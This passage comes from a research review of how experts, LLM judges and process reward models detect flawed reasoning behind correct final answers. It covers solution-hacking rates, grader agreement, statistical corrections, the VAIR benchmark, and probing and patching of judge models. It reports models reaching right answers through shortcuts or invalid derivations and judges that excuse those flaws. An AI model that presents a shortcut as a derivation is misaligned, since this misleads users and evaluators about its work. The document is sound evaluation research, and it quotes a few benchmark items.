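They also tested prompts that forbid shortcuts. The strictest told models to commit to a method first and to say that they could not solve the problem if any key step was a guess. On 1,008 solutions to hard problems, it cut the hack rate from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. Derivation-adjusted accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy came from answers that the panel already classed as hacked. The models seldom replaced a shortcut with a proper derivation, and they declined to answer 22.5% of the time. One weakness of this test is that the prompt and the panel are based on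 the same expert marks, so a model that follows the prompt may learn to write in a way that the panel is less likely to class as hacked.

Ren and colleagues also ran a ProcessBench-style step checker on 226 correct-answer solutions to see whether looking for wrong steps would find hacks. It flagged 85% of the 109 hacks but also 53% of the 117 clean solutions. They report a precision of about 42%, but these rates give 60% on this sample. At the same rates, precision would be 42% if roughly 31% of solutions were hacks. Ren and colleagues attribute the flags on clean solutions to local slips, so a solution can be clean by their definition and still contain an invalid step.

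## How much error expert labels and automatic graders carry

Researchers usually count a disagreement between a detector and an expert as the detector's error, but sometimes the expert is wrong, and sometimes two experts would also have disagreed with each other. Full proofs are useful for measuring errors in expert grading because many proof problems state the conclusion in advance, so graders have little to mark except the argument.

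### How often experts agree about a proof

Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians for *IMProofBench*. Each problem's author grades the models' proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution), without knowing which model wrote which proof. To test the grading, several mathematicians independently graded answers to 18 of the problems, producing 144 pairs of marks. The two marks were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%. Cohen's kappa was 0.40, which implies that chance alone would produce identical marks about 27% of the time.

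The graders also answered yes-or-no questions about each proof.

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does the proof cite facts that don't exist? | 74.4% |
| Does it contain a conceptual error? | 74.0% |
| Does it contain a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Does it contain faulty logic? | 66.7% |

Graders agreed most on the end result and least on faulty logic, the criterion closest to validity. The percentages leave out pairs in which either grader answered "not sure", so they probably overstate agreement.

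The 66.7% agreement between graders limits what validation against a single expert can show. If two graders make mistakes independently and equally often, each must be right about 79% of the time, since 0.79² + 0.21² is about 0.67. A perfect detector would then match one such grader on only about 79% of proofs, and anyone who trusted that grader's labels would count the other 21% as the detector's errors.

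Schmitt and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because the second grader didn't know that a theorem cited in the proof existed and applied, and so marked a correct proof as wrong. The author of a problem is less likely to do this, so the benchmark's official marks are probably more accurate than these figures suggest. Real errors are also hard to spot, because a model typically adds just one false claim or simplifying assumption and may call it a "well-known result".

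Labels are more reliable when more than one expert grades each proof. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts to grade more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems, and assigned them problems in the fields they publish in. Two experts graded each problem independently whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements. For a yes-or-no label, this amounts to a majority vote of three. If each expert were right 79% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the final label would be right about 89% of the time. The procedure can't correct a mistake that the first two experts share, because the third is consulted only when they disagree.

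A shared marking scheme also seems to help. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts graded 435 proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7, after practising together and with a marking scheme for each problem. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their marks on these were within one point 87.5% of the time. That is close to the 89.6% for research problems, but one point is a much smaller part of a 7-point scale than of the 3-point scale used there. Competition problems are also easier to grade because they have published solutions.

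### Averages can hide bad grades

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, use a problem to show why olympiad markers want a full proof. The task is to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried g(x) = ax + b, found that a must be 5, and gave g(x) = 5x as the only solution. The answer is correct, but o3 considered only straight lines, so its argument would earn few points or none.

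ProofAutoGrader grades proofs automatically by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 public models, the average grade it gave each model correlated with the average from human experts at 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

These correlations are weak evidence about the grading of any single proof. A grader that gave every proof one point too many would have a correlation of 1. Errors that vary from proof to proof also mostly cancel in an average. On the basic problems, the human averages for the 14 models range from 11.9% to 89.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.4 percentage points. If a grader's errors on single proofs were independent, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points out of 7, it would be almost useless for judging one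 proof. But the error in its average over 30 proofs would have a standard deviation of only 2.6/√30, or about 0.47 points, which is 6.8 percentage points. The correlation would then be 23.4/√(23.4² + 6.8²), or 0.96. ProofAutoGrader may be far more accurate than this, but the correlation doesn't show that it is.

On the advanced problems, the correlation also depends heavily on one model. A version of Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7%, while most of the others scored below 25%. That model accounts for about 61% of the variance in the human averages, so a grader could get a high correlation largely by scoring it well above the rest.

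Luong and colleagues also compared the grades proof by proof, in a confusion matrix of 840 solutions. The most common mix-up was between "incorrect" and "partial", which are worth 0 and 1 points. Both grades mean the proof is unsound, so this matters little to someone checking only for soundness. Other mistakes are more serious. In one proof, a model concluded that B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C. The human gave the proof 0, but ProofAutoGrader accepted the step. In another, a model found a new route to the result but left a condition out of its main lemma. The human saw that the condition was easy to supply and gave 6 out of 7, while ProofAutoGrader gave 0 because the lemma was false as written.

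Models do much worse when they grade single proofs without a reference solution or guidelines. Luong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 human-graded proofs, spread roughly evenly over four grades, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right grade for 44.3%, and o3, the most accurate, for 54.0%. Two differences could explain why these results are worse than ProofAutoGrader's, since these graders had less information and their errors were not averaged out.

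### Too much credit and too little

Ma and colleagues separated the effect of information from the effect of averaging. They had o3 grade the same 435 proofs with different materials and measured how far each grade was from the experts'.

| Materials | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution added | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
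| Marking scheme added | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Both added | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |
| Both added, median of five runs | 0.93 | +0.01 | 77.7% |

The last row is ProofGrader, the final grader. The marking scheme accounts for most of the improvement. Without any materials, o3 especially overscored bad proofs. It gave those that experts scored from 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many, which is the worst kind of mistake for a detector of flawed reasoning.

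ProofGrader's bias is almost zero because its errors in the two directions cancel, but 22% of its grades are still more than one point off. Ma and colleagues put over-crediting at 10.8% and under-crediting at 12.2%. ProofGrader tends to over-credit proofs that follow the marking scheme's structure or use advanced techniques, even when a central claim is false. It also treats some fatal errors, such as a broken reduction to a simpler case, as minor gaps. When it under-credits a proof, it has often penalised an early slip that the proof later recovers from, counted one flaw twice, or required a justification that experts didn't.

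A marking scheme may help an automatic grader match expert grades partly because the experts used the same scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme, even one generated by the same model and prompt as the original, its grades moved further from the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the original schemes, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. A fault in one of the others could lead the expert and the grader to make the same mistake, which would make the grader look accurate.

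Gonzalez and colleagues gave seven judge models detailed rubrics that experts had refined, and several still graded too generously. Llama 4 Maverick inflated average scores by up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.5 by up to 0.18. Llama failed 9.8% of proofs, while the human experts failed 32.3%. Even if the experts also failed every proof that Llama failed, Llama's recall on bad proofs would be only 30% (9.8/32.3).

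### Who is right when judges and humans disagree

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive open-weight models as judges on the same 1,000 graded proofs, but gave them reference solutions. A proof passes if it scores at least 6 out of 7. The strictest rule required all three judges to pass it.

| | Judges fail it | Judges pass it | Total |
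|---|---|---|---|
| Humans fail it | 614 | 45 | 659 |
| Humans pass it | 76 | 265 | 341 |

This panel catches 93% of unsatisfactory proofs and wrongly flags 22% of satisfactory ones. A majority vote of the same judges lowers these rates to about 84% and 9%. On a sample of 200 proofs, the best of the cheap judges did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of them cost about a hundredth as much as Claude.

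The strict panel and the humans disagree on 121 proofs. The grading scale explains some of these disagreements, but at most 32, or about a quarter. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge had to choose between 1 and 6 for a proof it would otherwise have given a 5. The humans had given a 4 or 5 to 32 of the 45 proofs that only the judges passed.

Grayzel then had GPT-5.5 grade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the humans on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18. The sample overrepresented proofs that the judges had passed, and weighting it to match all 121 disputed proofs makes the split almost even. GPT-5.5's decisions often depended on a single technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A third model can't settle who was right, but if GPT-5.5 were always right, the human verdict would be wrong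 on about 6% of the 1,000 proofs, plus any that the humans and judges both got wrong.

The error rates also varied between sets of proofs. Of the three judges, Gemma-4-31B had the lowest kappa on these proofs (0.60) but the highest on the 435 proofs from Ma and colleagues (0.73). DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest kappa on these proofs and the lowest on those from Ma and colleagues.

### Correcting a flagged rate

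The rule given earlier for recovering a base rate, here called the true rate, comes from splitting a detector's flags into two groups:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate − false-alarm rate = true rate × (recall − false-alarm rate)

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

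Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Ren and colleagues claim that their solution-hacking rates are lower bounds, because their panel of judge models misses more hacks than it falsely flags. On the expert-marked solutions, the panel had a recall of 61.2% and a false-alarm rate of 16.8%. This false-alarm rate is consistent with the published rates. Experts called 35.2% of the solutions hacks and the panel flagged 32.4%, which implies a false-alarm rate of (0.324 − 0.612 × 0.352)/0.648, or 16.8%.

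The calculation below is this report's, not Ren and colleagues'. It applies the correction to the same panel's hack rates, which count solutions whether their answers are right or wrong.

| Solutions | Flagged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Easy textbook problems | 2.2% | −33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.3% | −10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0% | 12% |
| Contest problems, all models | 28.3% | 26% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all models | 37.4% | 46% |
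| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 98% |

Under these error rates, 1,000 solutions by GPT-5.5 would contain about 116 hacks. The panel would miss 45 of them but wrongly flag 149 of the 884 clean solutions. The reported rate would be nearly twice the true one, so low recall alone does not make a reported rate a lower bound. Misses and false alarms would be equal in number if the true rate were 0.168/(0.168 + 0.388), or about 30%. The panel reports too many hacks when the true rate is lower than that and too few when it is higher, as in the expert-marked set, where 35% of solutions were hacks.

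### Why the corrected rates are unreliable

A true rate can't be negative, so the measured error rates can't be right for every row of that table. If the panel wrongly flagged 16.8% of clean solutions on the easy problems, it would have flagged about 100 of the 603 solutions there, but it flagged only about 13. Its false-alarm rate on those problems must be close to 2% or lower. The correction also implies that nearly everything GPT-4.1 wrote was a hack, which is hard to believe.

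Sampling error is also large. Even if the 293 expert-marked solutions were a fair sample of GPT-5.5's work, the corrected 12% would have a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 23%, which includes the uncorrected 22%.

The expert-marked set over-represents solutions that an earlier single judge had flagged. Ren and colleagues chose 107 solutions that the judge had flagged and 193 that it had passed, so about 36% of the set was flagged, compared with about 22% of the same models' ordinary solutions when the three subjects count equally. The set therefore has too many clean solutions that look like hacks and too many hacks that are easy to catch, which raises both the measured false-alarm rate and the measured recall.

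In the expert-marked set, the earlier judge had a recall of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 21%. Reweighting the published figures to a 22% flagged rate lowers these to about 46% and 12%. The final panel's rates probably fall as well, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was usually the earlier judge and is also on the panel. If the panel's real rates were 45% and 10%, GPT-5.5's corrected figure would be 34% instead of 22%.

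Ren and colleagues made a different correction for the earlier judge, which handles the uneven sampling better. They estimated the share of hacks separately among the solutions it had flagged and those it had passed, then combined the two in their ordinary proportions:

true rate = (hack share among flagged × flagged rate) + (hack share among passed × (1 − flagged rate))

For the three models whose solutions the experts marked, this raised the estimate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. Using the paper's hack share for each subject gives smaller increases in mathematics and chemistry, to about 33% in both, perhaps because the team calculated each model separately. Both calculations support the lower-bound claim for those three models under the earlier judge, but they provide little evidence about GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3, because no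 expert marked their solutions.

The voting rule is another obstacle, because flagging a solution required both votes from two judges for the expert-marked models, but only two votes from three judges for GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3. A three-judge majority flags every solution that any two of its judges both flag, so its false-alarm rate on similar solutions should be at least as high as a pair's. This makes Kimi-K3's 12.3% even harder to reconcile with 16.8%.

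Only one expert labeled each solution, and these labels also contain errors. If the experts missed hacks in 19 of the 190 solutions they called clean, and the panel caught 61% of those, then about 12 of the panel's 32 apparent false alarms would be correct. Its real false-alarm rate would be about 20/171, or 12%.

### Adding automatic grades to a small expert sample

These problems arise from measuring error rates on one set of solutions and using them on another. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by having experts label a random sample of the set in question. The detector grades everything, and the sample shows how far its flagged rate is off:

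estimated true rate = flagged rate in the whole set + (expert rate − flagged rate) in the sample

Suppose a detector flags 22% of 3,000 solutions. In a random sample of 200 of them, it flags 23%, and experts find that 30% are flawed. Adding the difference of 7 percentage points to 22% gives an estimate that 29% of all the solutions are flawed. Even a badly biased detector doesn't bias this estimate, because the sample measures the detector's bias.

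A poor detector may still make the estimate less precise than using the expert labels alone. Ren and colleagues' panel disagreed with the experts on about 25% of solutions. If they disagreed as often in a random sample, the correction term would vary slightly more than the expert labels, and a researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the panel. A later version of the method solves this by multiplying the detector's flags by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, in both places where they appear.

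With the best weight and a large supply of ungraded solutions, the detector multiplies the effective number of expert labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. For the solution-hacking panel, ρ is about 0.45, so 100 expert labels would act like about 126. For Grayzel's strict panel, ρ is about 0.73, so 100 would act like about 212. An automatic grader can therefore save a good deal of expert time, but only if it agrees with experts on individual solutions, not just on average.

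The method takes the expert labels as the truth. If experts overlook a particular kind of flaw, so will the estimate.

### Estimating without a gold standard

Latent-class methods need no trusted label. They infer the true state of each solution from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect graders.

Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It can start by treating the majority vote on each solution as provisionally correct, and it uses those votes to estimate every grader's recall and false-alarm rate. It then uses these rates to recompute the probability that each solution is flawed, giving more weight to the graders that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Three graders are enough in principle to estimate these quantities. Their yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers,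 and there are seven unknowns to estimate, the base rate and two error rates for each grader.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two graders can be enough if they both examine two sets of solutions with different base rates. Each set provides three independent numbers, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns (two base rates and four error rates). The method requires each grader to have the same error rates in both sets. Easy and hard problems may therefore be unsuitable as the two sets. Their base rates differ greatly, but the 2.2% flagged on easy problems suggests that error rates differ between them too.

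Both methods, in their standard form, also assume that the graders' mistakes are independent once the true label is known. If one grader misses a flaw, the others must be no more likely to miss it than any other flaw. This assumption fails if graders share a bias, such as a tendency to accept an argument because its final answer is right.

Suppose 30 of 100 solutions are flawed. Three judges all catch the 15 obvious flaws, miss the 15 subtle ones, and never flag a sound solution, so they agree on all 100. A latent-class model fitted to their labels would estimate that 15% of the solutions are flawed and that every judge is perfect, when the true rate is 30% and each judge has a recall of 50%. Adding more solutions, or more judges that miss the same kind of flaw, would not correct these estimates.

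Real judges make many of the same mistakes. Grayzel's published figures imply that, of the 659 proofs that human graders failed, DeepSeek passed 63, GPT-OSS-120B passed 120 and Gemma passed 183. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be expected to pass about 3 of these proofs, but all three passed 45. Borderline proofs probably explain much of the excess, since the human graders had given 4 or 5 points to 32 of the 45, but the remaining 13 are about four times the expected number. A latent-class model would treat nearly all 45 as good proofs.

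Ren and colleagues' judges also agreed with each other more than with experts. Gemini and Claude agreed on 92.5% of a sample of 300 solutions, with a kappa of 0.81. On a different sample, their kappas with the experts were only about 0.53 and 0.52. The judges probably share errors, or at least a standard that the experts don't hold.

Statisticians can add terms to a latent-class model for errors the judges share, but each term is another unknown that the judges' votes alone may not determine. A few expert labels can help, especially on solutions that every judge passed. In the example with 100 solutions, the judges pass 85 unanimously, and 15 of those are flawed. An expert who carefully read 20 of the 85, chosen at random, would find three or four flawed ones on average.

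## Flaws planted in solutions whose answers stay correct

Researchers can take a sound solution, damage one part of the reasoning, and leave the final answer unchanged. They can then label the solution as flawed without relying on graders to find the flaw. This avoids grading errors, since a grader may misjudge a finished solution and several graders may make the same mistake.

### Why the answer must not change

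If a planted flaw changed the answer, a judge model could reject the solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but still gives 1/4, so comparing answers would not reveal the flaw.

A detector that uses only the problem and the final answer must give the sound and flawed versions of a solution the same verdict. Over many pairs, its recall on the flawed versions would equal its false-alarm rate on the sound ones. Recall minus false-alarm rate therefore roughly measures how much the reasoning helps a detector.

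Two earlier benchmarks have only part of this design. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions by the model PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. The errors are PaLM 2's own, and people labelled most of them. For most tasks, the team deliberately chose 85% of solutions with wrong answers and 15% with right ones. The set still contains many flawed solutions with right answers. On the logical deduction task, annotators found a mistake in 294 of 300 solutions, but only 255 had wrong answers, so at least 39 of the 45 with right answers were flawed. GPT-4 was the best at locating the first mistake, with 52.9% accuracy over all tasks. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models do better.

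For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite sound solutions to include errors of specified types, and people checked 10% of the results. These errors can change the final answer. In one example, a planted 10% transaction fee turns a correct $1,250 into $1,375. The published examples of redundant and circular steps keep the correct answer, but most of the others do not.

### The VAIR study

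In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), a dataset of 1,001 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench. It covers four kinds of flaw, all of which leave the final answer correct.

| Flaw | How the team made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | Deleted a fact from the problem but kept the solution that uses it | 258 |
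| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had Gemini 3 Flash assert the right answer in academic language without deriving it | 256 |

Two control sets contain 861 solutions each. One pairs the original problems with their sound solutions, and the other contains solutions that Gemini 3 Flash wrote with both faulty reasoning and a wrong answer. Judges graded every solution from 0 to 3 using a rubric and six graded examples, and only a 3 counted as a pass. Nine models took part, and each also solved the original problems.

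The team gave 195 American adults the same rubric and examples. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Pass a sound solution | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Reject a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Reject a flawed solution from VAIR | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

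On the VAIR solutions, OpenAI's o1 scored 25.2%, GPT-5 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. The other four, including GPT-6 Astra, fell between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini. For 258 of the solutions, a deleted premise makes the problem unsolvable, so a judge could reject them by trying the problem itself, without reading the reasoning. Doing only that would score 25.8%, slightly above o1's score.

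Sun and colleagues emphasise the gap between solving and judging, which is 6.3 percentage points for people and much larger for most of the models. But the gap also grows with solving ability. Claude Fable 5 caught more flaws than people did, yet its gap is larger because it solves nearly every problem.

The human and model scores are also not directly comparable. The people saw only grade-school problems, while the models' scores include competition problems, which the models judged less accurately. People also rejected 16.9% of the sound solutions, compared with 3.4% to 9.5% for the models. Recall minus false-alarm rate is about 58 points for people, at most 48 for GPT-5, and at least 74 for Claude Fable 5.

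The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many had trouble with shuffled steps and all did badly on missing steps. People rejected close to 50% of the solutions with missing steps, but only 17% of the sound ones. Sun and colleagues describe the 50% as near chance, but people who were guessing would have rejected both kinds equally often.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), models planted the flaws themselves. Each model wrote a right answer with a deliberately bad explanation, then judged whether the explanation supported the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ten models averaged 0.58, compared with 0.79 when the answer was wrong too. GPT-5 scored −0.05 with right answers and 0.59 with wrong ones. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 1.00 and 0.89, so being able to solve problems doesn't seem to guarantee being able to judge explanations.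 These labels are weaker than VAIR's because if GPT-5 failed to write a bad explanation when asked for one, it would have been marked wrong for correctly accepting it.

### Process reward models on the same solutions

Process reward models score individual steps, so they might depend less on the final answer. Sun and colleagues tested three of them, along with Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to the four grades. They rejected a solution if a process reward model scored any step below 0.5. For a process reward model that writes out its checks, they instead rejected the solution if the final verdict was "incorrect".

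Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the VAIR solutions, the best VAIR result of the four. GPT-5 rejected 51.6% of the VAIR solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also rejected 20.7% of sound solutions, so its recall minus false-alarm rate is 47 points, about the same as GPT-5's. It caught 91% of circular solutions but 49% of those with a missing step. The other three caught fewer missing steps, down to 18%.

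Sun and colleagues suggest two causes but did not test either. The first is that a model may give too little weight to context, so it passes a step that looks correct on its own even when the step it depends on is missing. The second is training labels based on continuations. A capable model that continues from a solution with a gap will often fill the gap and reach the right answer, so the step after the gap gets a good label.

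### How the judges reach their verdicts

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the failure to answer confirmation bias, in which a judge works out the answer, finds it in the solution, and then overrates the reasoning.

The high scores on the wrong-answer controls are weak evidence for this, because those solutions contain different flaws. Gemini could use arithmetic mistakes, wrong formulas or misread problems, which may be easier to spot than a missing step. Sun and colleagues did rule out writing style as the explanation. They made 240 new wrong-answer solutions in the style of the originals, and five models still rejected between 88.8% and 99.6% of them, but the flaws in those solutions were still of a different kind.

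They therefore looked at the judges' reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled each judge's chain of thought, or a summary where the full text was unavailable. One label recorded whether the judge solved the problem first or went through the solution line by line. The other recorded whether the judge missed the flaw, noticed something odd but excused it, or penalised it. On VAIR solutions, judges often solved the problem first, and they frequently missed or excused the flaw, though the excuses mostly disappeared when the answer was wrong.

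These labels are fairly noisy. On 100 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, Haiku agreed with them on the first question 73% of the time (a kappa of about 0.45). Haiku's instructions also defined a judge that solves the problem first as one that "glosses over the student's actual reasoning steps", so a judge that solved the problem and then read carefully had no obvious category. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought may not be faithful, so they also examined the activity inside four open models.

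### Reading a model's activations with probes

When a language model reads text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these numbers. For a list of activations h, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where the weights w and the constant b come from training, and p is the estimated probability that, in this case, the solution is sound. If a probe works on solutions outside its training set, the activations contain information that separates sound solutions from flawed ones. The model doesn't necessarily use that information.

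Sun and colleagues trained a probe on activations at the last token of each solution, just before the judge began its evaluation. The training data were sound solutions that the judge had passed and flawed solutions that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right on about 89% of held-out cases of these two kinds, but on fewer than half of the flawed solutions that the judge had passed. Sun and colleagues conclude that a correct answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of invalid reasoning.

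A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to predict the judge's verdict instead of detecting validity. The judge was always correct in the training cases, so predicting its verdict would work just as well there. In the cases where the judge was fooled, such a probe would also label the reasoning sound, and so score below chance.

A second probe, trained on all three groups, avoids this problem because the label and the verdict sometimes differ. Sun and colleagues report that it performed near chance on the fooled cases and call those cases linearly inseparable from valid reasoning, but a breakdown by flaw in their appendix suggests otherwise.

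| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B, judge | GPT-oss-20B, probe | Qwen3-235B, judge | Qwen3-235B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

The judge, GPT-oss-20B, caught 22.8% of shuffled solutions, while the probe identified 84.0%. If both figures cover the same solutions, the probe identified at least 79% of those the judge missed (61.2 of 77.2 percentage points). The activations therefore seem to contain information about shuffled steps even when the judge passes the solution. That information might only be that the steps are out of order, which the judge may not count as a flaw.

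Sun and colleagues also trained probes on activations at ten points in the judge's chain of thought. In the fooled cases, the estimated probability that the solution was sound started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. This could show the correct answer gradually making the judge less doubtful about the reasoning. But these probes were also trained only on cases where the verdict was correct, so the rise may instead reflect the judge forming its verdict.

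### Replacing the answer inside the model

A probe can show only a correlation, but causal patching tests whether a particular part of the model's activity affects its output. The researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one place and saves the second text's activations at that place. The researcher then reruns the first text, replacing its activations there with the saved ones. If the output changes, the replacement must have caused it.

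Sun and colleagues applied this to flawed solutions that had fooled the judge and had whole-number answers. The second text was the same solution with the answer raised by 1. The table shows how often the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect". The single layer was the one where a probe had worked best.

| Judge | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
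|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer clearly affects the judge's verdict, and the effect did not differ significantly between kinds of flaw. But a changed verdict alone doesn't show confirmation bias, because a perfect judge would also reject a solution after someone changed its right answer to a wrong one. It would be evidence of confirmation bias if the judge noticed the original flaw once the right answer was gone.

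In one published example, the judge, GPT-oss-20B, passed a circular solution that simplified an algebraic expression by appealing to an invented "Axiom of Distributional Necessity". After the patch changed 21a⁵ to 22a⁵ in the answer, the judge rejected the solution because the coefficient was wrong. Its quoted reasoning does not mention the axiom, yet the study classes this as a strict rejection of the flaw. Counting only rejections that cite the planted flaw would give a better test. Patching wrong answers into sound solutions would also help, by showing how often the judge rejects a solution for its answer alone.

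Qwen3-4B still passed about half of these solutions when both the reasoning and the written answer were wrong, so a correct answer can't fully explain why it passes flawed solutions.

The evidence as a whole fits answer confirmation bias, but it also fits judges that check answers fairly well and are lenient about how a solution presents its reasoning. Sun and colleagues suspect that training models mainly to reach correct answers is responsible, though they did not compare training methods. Whether bias or leniency is the better explanation depends partly on whether the planted flaws are serious enough that a judge should reject the solution.

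### Are the planted flaws really invalid?

In one VAIR problem, Henry rides 60 miles and makes two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The researchers deleted the subtraction 40 − 15 = 25 from the solution, so it finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop and then concludes that he rode 25 miles between stops. DeepSeek R1 called the omission minor and gave full marks. The study classes this response as making excuses for a flaw.

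If validity means that each written step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, this solution is valid, because the problem gives the 15 miles and 25 follows from them. A teacher who wanted to see all the working might take off a mark, but the argument contains no false inference. In a harder problem, a missing step could be the main difficulty and leaving it out would be serious, but VAIR gives both cases the same label.

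The grading instructions don't settle the matter either. The rubric mentions "logical leaps", but none of the six examples loses marks for a missing step. One example skips a subtraction, but the stated reason for its grade of 0 is that it invents premises. People passed about half of the solutions with a missing step, which suggests many graders did not regard the omission as a flaw.

The instructions are clearer about shuffled steps, since one example gives a grade of 1 to a solution with its steps out of order. A judge that gave such a solution a 3 was not following the rubric, but it is less clear that the reasoning was invalid. In a problem about how long Jake watched a television show, the shuffled solution uses a total of 22 hours before it adds up the days to get 22. Every equation is true and nothing is missing. GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" but found no logical flaw. The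 probe and patching experiments used a different prompt, which listed gaps, invalid steps and invented premises as reasons to reject a solution but did not mention order. This may help to explain GPT-oss-20B's 22.8%.

Deleting a premise leaves the question without a determinate answer, so a solution that gives a number is wrong for the problem the judge sees. Such solutions are useful for testing whether a judge notices invented information, but they are not flawed-but-correct solutions in the usual sense.

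Circular solutions come closest to a right answer with no argument behind it, though even these can be debatable. In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution appeals to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also says that 20 is the number which, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60". GPT-6 Astra treated this as the equation t + 2t = 60 in words and gave full marks, though the study describes that equation as one "the student never wrote". The solution states the condition the answer must meet but never shows how to get 20 from it.

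The models therefore do best on the flaw that is most clearly invalid and worst on the one that is easiest to defend, so VAIR's overall scores probably understate how well they detect false inferences. The scores are also weak evidence of how well they detect flaws that models produce unprompted, such as inferring a general formula from a few cases. VAIR excludes such flaws by design, and circular solutions full of invented principles don't look much like ordinary model output.

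### Hiding the answer from the judge

If seeing a right answer biases judges, one remedy is to hide it. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* takes a step toward this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from examples. The puzzles are variations on simple concepts such as inside and outside, and their designers meant them to be easy for people (*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, 2023). One model attempted 160 puzzles three times each. A separate judge read only the reasoning and scored how well it captured the concept, regardless of whether the output was correct.

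The score and the output's correctness disagreed in 38% of the 480 attempts. These disagreements include wrong outputs after good reasoning, so 38% is not the share of flawed-but-correct solutions. The figure is also not corrected for the judge's mistakes.

A judge may still learn the answer when the output is hidden. Reasoning often states the answer before the final line, and deleting every mention of it would create the kind of gap that makes VAIR's labels debatable. A capable judge can also solve the problem itself. If it works out that Henry rode 25 miles and reads a solution that has reached 40 miles with 15 still to subtract, it can supply the missing step, and the bias can return.

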